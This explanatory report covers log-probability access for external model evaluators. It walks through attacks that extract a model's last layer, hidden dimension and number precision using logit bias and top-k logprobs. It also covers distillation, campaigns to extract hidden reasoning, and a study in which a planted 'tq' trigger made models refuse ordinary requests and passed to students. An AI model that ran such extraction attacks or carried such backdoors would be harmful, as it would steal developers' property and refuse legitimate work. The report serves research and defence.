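# Restricting logit and log-probability access for external model evaluators

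## What logits and log-probabilities are and how an API exposes them

A large language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Before each new token, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens it can read or write. These scores determine how likely each token is to come next. The companies with the strongest models mostly keep them on their own servers and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send a prompt and receive a reply. The company decides how many of the scores the API returns with the text. Outside testers want the scores because they can use them to measure things that text alone shows poorly. Competitors and attackers may want them too, because the scores contain information about the model itself.

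### From a prompt to probabilities

The model splits the prompt into tokens and passes them through its layers. For the next token's position, the earlier layers produce a single internal vector of h numbers, where h is the model's hidden dimension. The last layer multiplies this vector by the output projection matrix, which has V rows and h columns, to produce V logits, where V is the size of the vocabulary. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, write the whole model as softmax(W · g(p)), where p is the prompt, g(p) is the internal vector, W is the output projection matrix, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities.

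The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden dimension. Meta's freely downloadable Llama 3.1 405B has a hidden dimension of 16,384 and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, according to *Transformers*, a 2025 draft chapter of a Stanford textbook. Its output projection matrix therefore holds about 2.1 billion numbers (16,384 × 128,000), about half a percent of the model's parameters.

A logit can be any number, positive or negative. If $z_i$ is the logit of token i, softmax gives its probability as

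$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_V}}$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking the natural logarithm gives the log-probability, or logprob:

$$\log p_i = z_i - \log\left(e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_V}\right)$$

A log-probability of 0 means certainty, and lower values mean the token is less likely. Programmers prefer logarithms because the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and a product of several hundred small numbers becomes too small for a computer to store accurately. Adding the logarithms instead avoids this problem.

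Suppose a toy vocabulary has four tokens, A to D, with logits 3, 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 20.09, 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 31.19. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives the probabilities in the table. The three columns on the right show the effect of a user raising C's logit by 2.

| Token | Logit | Probability | Log-probability | Logit with +2 on C | Probability | Log-probability |
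|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.644 | -0.44 | 3 | 0.414 | -0.88 |
| B | 2 | 0.237 | -1.44 | 2 | 0.152 | -1.88 |
| C | 1 | 0.087 | -2.44 | 3 | 0.414 | -0.88 |
| D | 0 | 0.032 | -3.44 | 0 | 0.021 | -3.88 |

Suppose the logits had been 13, 12, 11 and 10. Every exponential and their sum would be larger by the same factor, which would cancel in the division and leave the probabilities unchanged. Log-probabilities therefore preserve the gaps between logits (A and B differ by 1 in both columns) but not their overall level. A developer that withheld logits but provided log-probabilities for the full vocabulary would conceal exactly one number per position.

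An API setting called logit bias can raise C's logit by adding a number the user chooses to the logits of selected tokens before the model picks one. Adding 2 to C's logit multiplies its odds by e², about 7.4. The probabilities of the other three tokens all shrink in the same proportion, so A remains 2.7 times as likely as B. Customers use the setting to ban a word or to limit a reply to a few permitted answers. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page gives a range of -100 to 100, where -100 effectively bans a token and 100 effectively forces it.

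Logit bias can also reveal log-probabilities that an API doesn't show. If the API returns them for only the two most likely tokens, it leaves out C, which ranks third. With the bias of +2, C ties with A and appears in the output. The user can then subtract the bias to find that C's log-probability without it is 2 below A's, at -2.44. Carlini and colleagues used this kind of query in an attack that recovered part of several commercial models.

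The temperature setting also changes the probabilities by dividing all the logits by a constant before softmax. *Large Language Models*, a 2026 draft chapter of the same textbook, explains that a value below 1 shifts probability towards the tokens that were already likely. At a temperature of 0.5, A's probability in the example rises from 0.644 to 0.865. A server may report log-probabilities from before or after this adjustment. vLLM's *V1 guide*, the manual for a popular open-source program that runs models on a server, gives the unadjusted values as the default. A tester sampling at 0.5 would therefore see -0.44, the log of 0.644, beside a token that the server picks about 86.5% of the time. Anyone comparing log-probabilities from two providers needs to know whether each one reports adjusted or unadjusted values.

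### What an API can return

The possible outputs run roughly from least to most informative:

1. Text only. The user can still estimate a probability by sending the same prompt many times and counting, and *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) sets out this method for models whose APIs withhold log-probabilities. Counting works for common tokens and badly for rare ones. Pinning down D's 0.032 to within a tenth of its value (one standard error) takes about 3,000 samples. A token with a chance of one in a million will probably not turn up in 100,000 samples at all, which leaves an estimate of zero.

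2. The log-probability of the sampled token. Each token of the reply comes with one number, and the sum gives the log-probability of the entire reply. This answers how likely the model was to write what it wrote. It leaves the alternatives dark: a user who receives B with -1.44 cannot tell that A was nearly three times as likely.

3. Top-k output, meaning log-probabilities for the k most likely tokens at each position. Now the user can see how close the runner-up came. If a question has single-letter options, the list will usually contain all of them, and the tester can compare them directly. For tokens off the list, only a bound remains: with k = 2 in the example, C and D share the leftover 0.119. OpenAI's reference page allows k up to 20, though support differs between models.

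4. Log-probabilities for text the user supplies. Here the model need not write anything. The user sends a passage, and the server returns the log-probability of every token in it given the tokens before. This can answer how likely one exact reply is, however improbable, which of several ready-made endings the model favours, and whether a document looks suspiciously familiar.

5. The full distribution: all V log-probabilities at every position. From these a user can compute any next-token probability, the spread of the distribution, or the effect of another temperature. It is a lot of data. For a vocabulary of 128,000, a reply of 500 tokens would come with 64 million numbers.

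Number 4 doesn't quite fit the ladder. It covers any text the user supplies, however unlikely, but only that text, while top-k output covers several alternatives but only likely ones. Some standard tests still depend on number 4. NVIDIA's *Evaluate LLMs Using Log-Probabilities* lists ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and TruthfulQA among the tests that need a completions endpoint (one that continues raw text) with log-probabilities and an "echo" option, which makes the server return the prompt with its reply. According to the *Chat templates* page of lm-evaluation-harness, a common open-source test program, likelihood tasks and multiple-choice tasks such as MMLU (a broad exam of school and professional knowledge) run only on completions endpoints, not chat endpoints. Evaluators therefore can't run these tests in their usual form on a chat API that returns log-probabilities only for its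 own replies.

Ordinary serving software can already return both log-probabilities and logits. vLLM returns log-probabilities for sampled tokens, for the top k, for the prompt, or, with a setting of -1, for the full vocabulary. NVIDIA's serving software, TensorRT LLM, can also return raw logits and the model's internal vectors, according to its *Additional Outputs* page. Some of these outputs require extra computation (vLLM stops reading from its cache of earlier prompts when it scores supplied text), but on servers like these, withholding an output is mostly a policy choice. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues wrote that they knew of no production model whose API returned complete logits.

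### Why one number is not enough for a reasoning model

If a model answers a yes-or-no question immediately, the log-probability of "yes" as the next token gives its chance of saying yes. Reasoning models first write a chain of thought, which may run to thousands of tokens, so the log-probability of the answer depends on both the question and that chain. When the model gets the same question again, it writes a different chain, and the answer has a different log-probability.

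What a tester usually wants is the overall chance of the answer. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) defines it as a sum over every possible chain of thought z:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, z)$$

Here x is the question, y is the answer, $\pi(z \mid x)$ is the probability that the model generates chain z, and $\pi(y \mid x, z)$ is the probability of the answer after that chain. Nobody can compute the sum directly, because a chain of only 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 could take 10^500 forms. *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) also writes the sum as an average, so a tester can estimate it by sampling chains, reading the answer's probability after each, and taking the mean.

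A single reading can be very misleading. Suppose 70% of a model's reasoning chains support "yes" and give it a probability of 0.99, while the other 30% support "no" and give "yes" a probability of 0.02. The overall probability of "yes" is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.02, or about 0.70, but no single run will show a figure close to that. Averaging the probabilities over many runs gives the right figure, but for the same precision it takes only about 6% fewer runs than counting how often the model says "yes". This is because nearly all the uncertainty lies in which chain the model writes. The saving is larger when the chains leave the answer more open.

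*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) tracks the probability of each final answer at each step of the reasoning, averaging over all the ways the rest could go. The first value is the answer's overall probability, and the last is its probability after a complete chain of reasoning. An API reports the last value, but testers usually want the first.

There is some evidence that the end of the series drifts towards false certainty. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model that handles images and text reasoned through and answered 200 problems from MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images. It was then asked to reason and answer again in further rounds, with all the earlier text still in view. The log-probabilities of the first answers were clearly below zero, but from the second round on they rose sharply towards zero, which looks like near-certainty.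 The paper argues that a single round of reasoning has the same effect, but more weakly. This toy experiment doesn't measure that directly, though another of the paper's results is consistent with it. On a different set of image questions, chains that mentioned the predicted answer more often tended to end in a higher probability for it, even when it was wrong.

A tester can skip the reasoning and score the answer straight after the question. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* treats the resulting "non-thinking" probability as a separate quantity. This probability describes the model with its reasoning switched off, which may behave quite differently from the product that customers use.

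Long answers are also difficult to score because the same solution can be written in many ways. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) points out that the answer may itself be a program or a proof, and its sum includes only chains that lead to the same string of text. Two programs that differ only in their variable names would count as different answers. A model's chance of writing a working program for a task is therefore spread over a huge number of strings, and an evaluator who scores one of them learns little about the total.

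### External evaluators and the three kinds of access

External evaluators are people or organisations outside the developer that test a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, often before its release. They include the independent research organisations METR and Apollo Research, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. What they can find depends partly on the access the developer gives them. The field describes this access with three terms borrowed from software testing.

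*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines three levels of access, and later work mostly follows its definitions. With black-box access, an evaluator can send inputs and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities from which it samples. White-box access gives full access to the weights (the model's learned parameters), the activations (the numbers passing between its layers) and the gradients (which show how a small change in each weight would alter the result), and lets the evaluator train the model further. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) differs slightly by counting some further training as grey-box. Both papers also count partial access to activations as grey-box, though a stricter division would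 reserve activations for white-box access. Log-probabilities are grey-box under all these definitions. Older security papers use the terms more loosely, and Carlini and colleagues call the models they attacked black-box even though the APIs returned log-probabilities. Most outside evaluations today have only black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

The same logits and log-probabilities that help evaluators can also help a developer's competitors. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have these values because they allow direct estimates of how a model performs, whereas sampling gives only a rough count. They also warn that a recipient could use log-probabilities to work out the model's size and architecture, which developers treat as trade secrets. A rival could also train its own model on them. Even an honest evaluator poses some risk, since its files can leak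 and its staff may also work with competing developers. Returning only text protects a developer against much of this, but the evaluator must then draw thousands of samples to estimate a probability that the server had already computed.

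## How output distributions reveal a model's last layer

The numbers an API returns can reveal some of a model's parameters, even if the weights never leave the provider's servers. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues used such numbers to find the hidden dimension of five OpenAI models and to reconstruct the output projection matrix of two. The attack uses linear algebra, and every step can be worked through by hand on a small enough model.

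### The rank argument

A logit vector is the output projection matrix W multiplied by an internal vector of h numbers. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, h is 2, and

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Three prompts then give these results:

| Prompt | Internal vector | Logit vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0) |
| 2 | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5) |
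| 3 | (0, 1) | (0, 1, 1, -1) |

The user sees only the logit vectors. The third is 0.6 times the first minus 0.2 times the second (its last entry is 0.6 × 0 − 0.2 × 5 = −1). Every later logit vector will also be a combination of the first two, because the internal vector has only two numbers to vary. Although each logit vector has four entries, they all lie in a two-dimensional plane. The user can therefore find h without seeing W, by collecting logit vectors until new ones stop adding independent directions. The number of independent directions, called the rank of the collection, is h.

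In a real model, rounding errors prevent any vector from being an exact mixture of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore stacked the vectors into a large matrix and computed its singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard factorisation that finds independent directions in the data and gives each one a size, called its singular value. For the three toy vectors, the singular values are 7.6, 3.2 and 0. In a real model, the values after the first h are tiny instead of zero, so Carlini and colleagues estimated h by finding the largest ratio between one value and the next. On Pythia 1.4B, an openly available model with an h of 2,048, the number of sizeable values grew with the number of prompts but stopped at 2,048. The method can't reveal h when there are fewer prompts than h.

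The method came within one of the correct h on five of the six open models tested, the largest of which was LLaMA 65B, with an h of 8,192. It gave 757 instead of 768 for GPT-2 Small because that model's internal vectors use only 757 directions at its default numerical precision. The method therefore measures how many dimensions a model uses, which is usually the number its designers chose.

The drop also reveals how a model rescales its internal vector just before the last layer. Most models use either LayerNorm, which first subtracts the vector's mean and so removes one dimension, or RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean. Carlini and colleagues detected the missing dimension in the outputs of ada and babbage, two older OpenAI models, after removing a constant offset that can mask it.

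### From the dimension to the matrix

The same logit vectors contain most of the information in W. If the user puts the first two side by side as columns, the result is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 2 & 1 \\ 3 & 4 \\ 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix} = W \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The left side is a copy of W with its columns mixed by G, an unknown 2 by 2 matrix that holds the two internal vectors the user never saw. In a real attack, the SVD produces such a copy from all the logit vectors at once, which reduces the effect of rounding.

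The copy keeps the relations between tokens. In W, row 3 is the sum of rows 1 and 2, and the same holds in the copy, where (3, 4) = (1, 3) + (2, 1). However, lengths and angles change. For example, rows 1 and 2 are at right angles in W but not in the copy. More queries can't completely remove this uncertainty. Carlini and colleagues proved that transforming W and making the opposite change in the earlier layers can produce a different model with identical outputs.

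Normalisation rescales all the internal vectors to the same length, which places them on a sphere, as Khilar (2026) explains in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*. W stretches that sphere into an ellipsoid. Fitting the ellipsoid to the logits determines W up to a rotation, which cuts the number of unknowns in G by about half. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2024 that this was possible but had no efficient algorithm for it. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) proposes using the ellipsoid to identify which model produced an output.

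### Rebuilding full vectors from a top-five list

The argument so far assumes complete logit vectors, which OpenAI's API didn't supply. It returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and accepted a logit bias. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) had already used logit bias to recover hidden probabilities, by finding the smallest bias that would make each token the most likely one. With log-probabilities available, Carlini and colleagues could do it far more cheaply:

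1. Send the prompt without any bias and note the most likely token, R, which serves as a reference.
2. Send the prompt again with the same large bias B on four other tokens. These four and R now fill the top five.
3. For each of the four, subtract R's log-probability and then B from the token's log-probability. The result is the gap between the two original logits.
4. Repeat with the next four tokens until the whole vocabulary is done.

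In symbols, if $y_i$ and $y_R$ are the log-probabilities in the biased reply, then

$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

The bias changes the normalising sum in both log-probabilities by the same amount, so the sum cancels when one is subtracted from the other. In a toy example, the logit vector is (1, 2, 3, 0), the API returns the top two log-probabilities, and the third token is the reference. With a bias of 10 on the fourth token, the API returns -0.0014 for the fourth and -7.0014 for the third. The difference is 7, and subtracting the bias gives -3, the correct gap between the two logits. Similar queries for the other two tokens complete the vector as (-2, -1, 0, -3), which is the original minus 3 in every entry. This constant differs from prompt to prompt and could add a false dimension, but subtracting each vector's average removes it.

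A large vocabulary means this takes many queries. With 100,000 tokens, one vector takes 25,000 queries, and a model with an h of 4,096 requires at least 4,096 vectors, or about 102 million queries. Finding h alone takes about 4.2 million, because it requires only slightly more than h entries from each vector. Using the bias to make the model repeat one token several times reduced the number of queries further. Each repetition lengthened the text before the next token, so a single reply gave log-probabilities for several different prompts.

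Shortening the list to a single entry wouldn't have stopped them. Lowering another token's logit by 1 makes the top token slightly more likely, by an amount that depends on the lowered token's probability. In the earlier example with tokens A to D, lowering D's logit by 1 moves A's log-probability from -0.440 to -0.420, and the user can calculate from this change that D's probability is 0.032. Because the changes are so small, rounding errors matter more. This method recovered logits to about 6 bits of precision, compared with 23 for the top-five method.

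### Targets, costs and accuracy

OpenAI gave Carlini and colleagues permission to attack five of its models and confirmed that each hidden dimension they found was exactly right. The last column is the root-mean-square difference between the real matrix and the copy.

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the full matrix | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
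| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 | 7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) | not attempted |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) | not attempted |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) | not attempted |

The best-known prices for GPT-3.5, $200 for its hidden dimension and $2,000 for its last layer, apply to the "instruct" version. The chat version in the last row would have cost four times as much. The researchers did not extract the matrices of the three newer models, to protect the weights, and they deleted the data from the attack. OpenAI also asked them not to publish the hidden dimensions of the two GPT-3.5 models.

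The errors are small. For the open models, whose real weights were available for checking, a randomly initialised matrix had an error of about 2 × 10⁻², roughly 30 to 40 times the errors for ada and babbage. The paper's introduction gives a mean squared error of 10⁻⁴, which doesn't match the table, since squaring the table's figures gives less than 10⁻⁶. All these errors are what remains after choosing the G that best fits the real matrix, which an attacker can't do without having that matrix.

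### A second estimate for GPT-3.5

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) found the same weakness independently and published it at almost the same time, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. OpenAI's API returned slightly different distributions when they repeated a prompt, perhaps because several copies of the model ran on different hardware. To tell these distributions apart, they left the two most likely tokens unbiased in every query. Biasing other tokens doesn't change the gap between these two tokens' log-probabilities, so they could use this gap to identify which version of the distribution each reply came from.

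They also showed that the first full vectors take the most calls to obtain. In the toy model, once the user has two independent logit vectors, any two entries of a new vector determine the rest. If it begins (a, b), the third entry must be a + b and the fourth 2a − b. For a model like GPT-3.5, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that this approach would reduce the number of calls needed for another full distribution from about 25,000 to about 800. One person could do the initial work and share the result with every other user.

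In February 2024, researchers collected nearly 6,000 output distributions from gpt-3.5-turbo. The singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650, which suggested a hidden width in that range. The researchers guessed 4,096 instead, because designers often choose powers of two and corrupted replies would raise the measured figure. Most known models of that width have about 7 billion parameters, so they inferred that gpt-3.5-turbo has about 7 billion active parameters.

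The measurement supports an upper limit of about 4,650 much better than it supports 4,096. Many models have widths that aren't powers of two, including OpenAI's own babbage-002 at 1,536 and two early LLaMA models at 5,120 and 6,656. All three widths are multiples of 128. So is 4,608, which falls inside the measured range without assuming that any replies were corrupted. OpenAI confirmed Carlini and colleagues' figures for two GPT-3.5 models but kept them private, so outsiders can't use them to check the guess. The evidence for the parameter count is even weaker because, as Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge, the total could be much higher in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

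### Reading the number format from 20 log-probabilities

Log-probabilities can also reveal the numerical precision at which a model computes its logits. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, ICLR 2026) describes a method that needs only one reply with a top-20 list and no logit bias.

The FP32 number format uses 32 bits. BF16 uses only 16 and is much less precise, so between 1 and 2 it can represent only multiples of 1/128. Developers often use shorter formats to make a model cheaper to run. An API normally reports log-probabilities in FP32 whatever format the model uses internally, and subtracting the normalising term from BF16 logits produces values that BF16 can't represent exactly. However, the same number is subtracted from every logit at a given position. If adding some single number back to all 20 log-probabilities at that position turns them all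 into values BF16 can represent, the logits were almost certainly in BF16.

Zhang and colleagues work through an example whose log-probabilities begin -1.0124, -2.3718, -2.8288 and -3.7936. Allowing for rounding, adding 3.1374 to each gives 2.125, 0.765625, 0.30859375 and -0.65625, all exact BF16 values. The search for this offset is quick because the first log-probability leaves at most 65,536 candidates, one for each possible BF16 value, and each of the others rules out more. The program tries the coarsest formats first and returns FP32 if none fits. The chance that 20 BF16 logits would all fit an 8-bit grid by accident is about 1 in 2¹⁰⁰.

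Finding the right number also recovers the original logits, including their overall level, which log-probabilities normally don't show. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) recovered that level by a different method, using only token choices and logit bias.

Zhang and colleagues sent 100 short prompts to each of ten production models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite appeared to use FP32 logits. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and the three GPT-4.1 models appeared to use BF16, and 97 to 100 of the prompts gave that result for each model.

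The BF16 results are stronger evidence than the FP32 ones. The program reports FP32 when no other format fits, and it would also do so if a provider computed logits in BF16 and then rescaled them in FP32. The method is also less reliable for very coarse formats. On a small open model with simulated formats, it mistook one 8-bit format for another in 11% of cases. No one outside the companies can confirm the production results, which cover only the logits. Other layers may use other formats. The authors call the leak relatively minor.

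### Whether the attack can reach deeper layers

The rank argument works because the last layer only multiplies and adds. Each earlier block includes a non-linear step, and Carlini and colleagues wrote that even one such step would break the attack. They thought the attack was unlikely to extend directly to the whole model but invited others to look for new methods.

Khilar argued in June 2026 that a better technique would not be enough to recover a model's inner layers precisely from its logits, because many different inner layers produce exactly the same logits. In a toy network with an h of 64, he changed 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one matrix without changing any output. That proportion follows from his design, which confined the layer's inputs to 8 of the 64 dimensions, so it is weak evidence about a large model. A thief who only wants a model that behaves the same way also doesn't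 need to recover weights that never affect the output. The result limits how exactly anyone can recover the weights, but it doesn't show whether someone could build a working copy.

Other work recovers weights from deeper in the network by assuming more access. In *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026) proved that a user can learn all the weights of a simple attention layer, the part of a model that draws on earlier positions in the text. The number of queries needed grows as the square of the layer's width. With inputs of just two vectors, the user can invert the layer's softmax, so each answer gives one linear equation for the unknown weights. But this works only if the user can input any vectors they choose, which a text API doesn't allow, and if the layer has a single attention head. Transformers normally run several heads side by side, and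 they also proved that different weights can give identical outputs in that case.

Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, attacked a feed-forward block, the part of each layer that holds many of a transformer's parameters. They recovered the directions of the block's first set of weights by measuring how its output curved as they made small changes to its input. With 8,193 queries to small image classifiers, the recovered directions had an average alignment above 0.91 with the real ones, where 1 is perfect. They then fitted the block's remaining weights and put the copy into the classifier. The modified classifier gave the same answer as the original on more than 92% of images.

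This attack also requires the attacker to feed any chosen numbers directly into the block and read its raw numerical output. The number of queries grows with the square of the block's input width. The classifiers had a width of 64. For Llama 3.1 405B, with a width of 16,384, the same formula gives about 537 million queries for each point the attacker examines. Neither this attack nor the one on attention starts from the log-probabilities that a language model's API returns. Both attacks matter more to a provider that might let outsiders run individual parts of a model than to one deciding whether to return a top-20 list.

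### What the extracted information is worth

An attacker who completes the last-layer attack has the model's hidden dimension, a transformed copy of one matrix, and a few facts about normalisation and number formats. The matrix is only a small part of a large model, and the attacker can't use it to answer a prompt because all the layers that turn text into an internal vector are missing.

Carlini and colleagues accept that learning this layer seems to have no immediate practical consequences, but they give other reasons for concern. The hidden dimension often correlates with a model's total size, and the stolen layer might make other attacks on the same model easier. Their main point is that the attack sets a precedent. They used two ordinary API settings to precisely extract parameters from a production model, which most researchers, themselves included, had assumed nobody could do.

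Finlayson and colleagues considered much the same attack and concluded that it posed little threat to providers. They argued that knowing the hidden dimension doesn't help a competitor improve its own model, and that copying a model by training on its outputs was already a known threat. They thought customers gained more from being able to check which model they were paying for than providers lost, and saw no need for providers to change their APIs.

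Google and OpenAI both changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them about the last-layer attack. OpenAI withheld the hidden dimensions of the GPT-3.5 models then in use, but let the researchers publish those of ada, babbage and babbage-002, because it had retired them and disclosure could no longer do harm. This suggests that a model's hidden dimension is commercially sensitive, but only until the model is retired. The direct loss from the attack looks small, and the stronger argument for caution is that a better attack might one day start from the same outputs.

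An external evaluator with access to full output distributions could unintentionally collect enough of them for the attack. Finding the hidden dimension h takes slightly more than h distributions, and each token in a reply supplies one. If h is 16,384, then 33 replies of 500 tokens would be enough to reveal h and a transformed copy of the last layer, without any logit bias.

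## What else outsiders can take from log-probabilities

Recovering a model's last layer takes thousands of distributions and gives an attacker little of immediate use, but developers have other reasons to withhold log-probabilities. A rival could use them to train a copy of the model, and a user could use them to work out the hidden instructions that a company places before each conversation. Log-probabilities can also guide searches for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, and they may make it easier to extract passages of training data. Outsiders can attempt all of this with text alone, so the case for withholding log-probabilities depends on how much they help.

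### Training a copy from probabilities or from text

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers often use it to make smaller versions of their own models. *KDFP* (2026) traces the form that uses probabilities to work by Hinton and colleagues in 2015. At each position in a text, the student computes its own next-token probabilities, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the teacher's:

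$$\mathrm{KL}(p \parallel q) = \sum_{i=1}^{V} p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the teacher's probability for token i and $q_i$ is the student's. The divergence is zero when the two agree on every token. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) averages it over all positions in a text to get the loss. In the earlier example, the teacher gives tokens A to D probabilities of 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032. If an untrained student gives each 0.25, the divergence is 0.44.

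Developers often apply a temperature above 1 to both distributions first. At a temperature of 2, D's probability rises from 0.032 to 0.10, so the student learns more from the teacher's ranking of unlikely tokens.

If the API returns only text, the student sees one token at each position instead of V probabilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the target is then 1 for that token and 0 for all the others, so the loss reduces to $-\log q_i$ for the token the teacher wrote. This is ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's replies, and the student can't tell from a reply containing A that B was the second most likely token.

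On average, though, text pushes the student towards the same probabilities. If the teacher samples from its unadjusted distribution, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log q_i] = \mathrm{KL}(p \parallel q) + H(p)$$

where H(p), the teacher's entropy, measures how spread out its distribution is. The entropy doesn't depend on the student, so the same student minimises both losses. In the example, the expected loss is 0.44 + 0.95, or 1.39. The drawback of text is noise. Most contexts in a long reply occur only once, so the student gets a single draw from a distribution that the full output would have given exactly. Log-probabilities save a rival data, but in principle enough text would teach the student the same thing.

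A rival doesn't need the full distribution to distill a model, either. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) describes distillation from only the k most likely tokens at each position, which top-k output provides. In the example, the top two tokens hold 88% of the probability.

*A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) points out that a student trained to match its teacher on a fixed set of texts must, in use, continue from its own words, which may look unlike anything in those texts. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to let the student write and have the teacher score the result. A rival could do this through an API that returns log-probabilities for supplied text, a function that evaluators also need for many standard tests.

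*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) compared two versions of this training. Learning from the teacher's full distribution gave scores of 84.1 and 60.0, while learning only from the teacher's log-probability for each token the student had written gave 82.1 and 57.3. An API that returned only the log-probability of each supplied token could therefore still be useful to a rival. Both versions used the teacher's probabilities, so the comparison doesn't show how well training on text alone would have worked.

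Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, did compare students with and without logits. They planted a backdoor in small teacher models, which learned to refuse ordinary requests containing the string "tq". They then trained smaller students on the teachers' replies to 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the string. Their score was the refusal rate on "tq" minus the average rate on six similar strings, such as "zx". These are the results for Qwen models with the string at the end of the request:

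| Student's training | Score | Refusals on "tq" |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompts, no teacher | 0.013 | about 10% |
| Teacher's text | 0.398 | 62% |
| Teacher's text and logits | 0.513 | 95% |

Text alone closed 77% of the gap in the score and about 61% of the gap in refusals. For Llama models with the string at a random place, it closed about half the gap in the score. These figures describe how well one planted habit passes between models of at most 3 billion parameters. They may not apply to mathematics or programming, the skills a competitor would want to copy.

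Matching probabilities token by token also requires the two models to share most of their vocabulary. The Gemma teachers had a slightly larger vocabulary than their students, so Sumit and colleagues used only the tokens both had. A rival whose model splits text differently could train on text directly, but to match probabilities it would need a way to translate between the two sets of tokens.

Other evidence on text-only training is mixed. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) reports that a student struggled to match its teacher's distribution over whole replies, even with a training schedule meant to cover more of the teacher's range. But *KDFP* calls text-only methods very effective, citing the chat models Vicuna and Alpaca. Fine-tuning on replies is the standard way to distil closed models such as GPT-5, according to *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation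 of Large Language Models* (2025).

### What the 2026 campaigns sought

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses the term adversarial distillation for copying a model in a way that often breaks its developer's terms of use. Its February 2026 brief, *Adversarial Distillation*, lists common methods, none of which uses log-probabilities. Most involve getting the teacher, the model being copied, to write out its reasoning, criticise someone else's, or explain how it grades an answer. In another, a separate model learns to tell the student's replies from the teacher's, and the student trains until that model can't. This gives the student feedback on its own writing without any scores from the teacher.

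Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* recounts that earlier in 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, MiniMax wanted examples of programming and tool use, and Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

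A campaign against OpenAI in July also targeted hidden reasoning, the chain of thought that companies usually conceal. OpenAI's system sent users this text in encrypted form, and they returned it with their next request. The Tribune reports that some operators copied an encrypted block into a different conversation and asked the model there to transcribe it. OpenAI counted 16,000 extraction requests from over 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, found related activity among more than 15,000 users, and said it had stopped the campaign by 28 July. It linked a core group to people associated with Moonshot. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that OpenAI described the attempts as "not necessarily successful" and gave no success rate.

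The same article summarises Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report, in which Anthropic said that Moonshot had relayed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, using 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Moonshot also allegedly saved coded records of Claude's reasoning and got Claude to turn them back into readable text in new sessions. In July, Moonshot had denied making its Kimi K3 model by distillation.

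OpenAI published test results for new defences on 20 November. In OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, automated attackers tried to recover reasoning that a model had written for an earlier prompt. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones. When they tried to recover reasoning for the current request, their success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. The tests were internal and compared different models as well as different safeguards.

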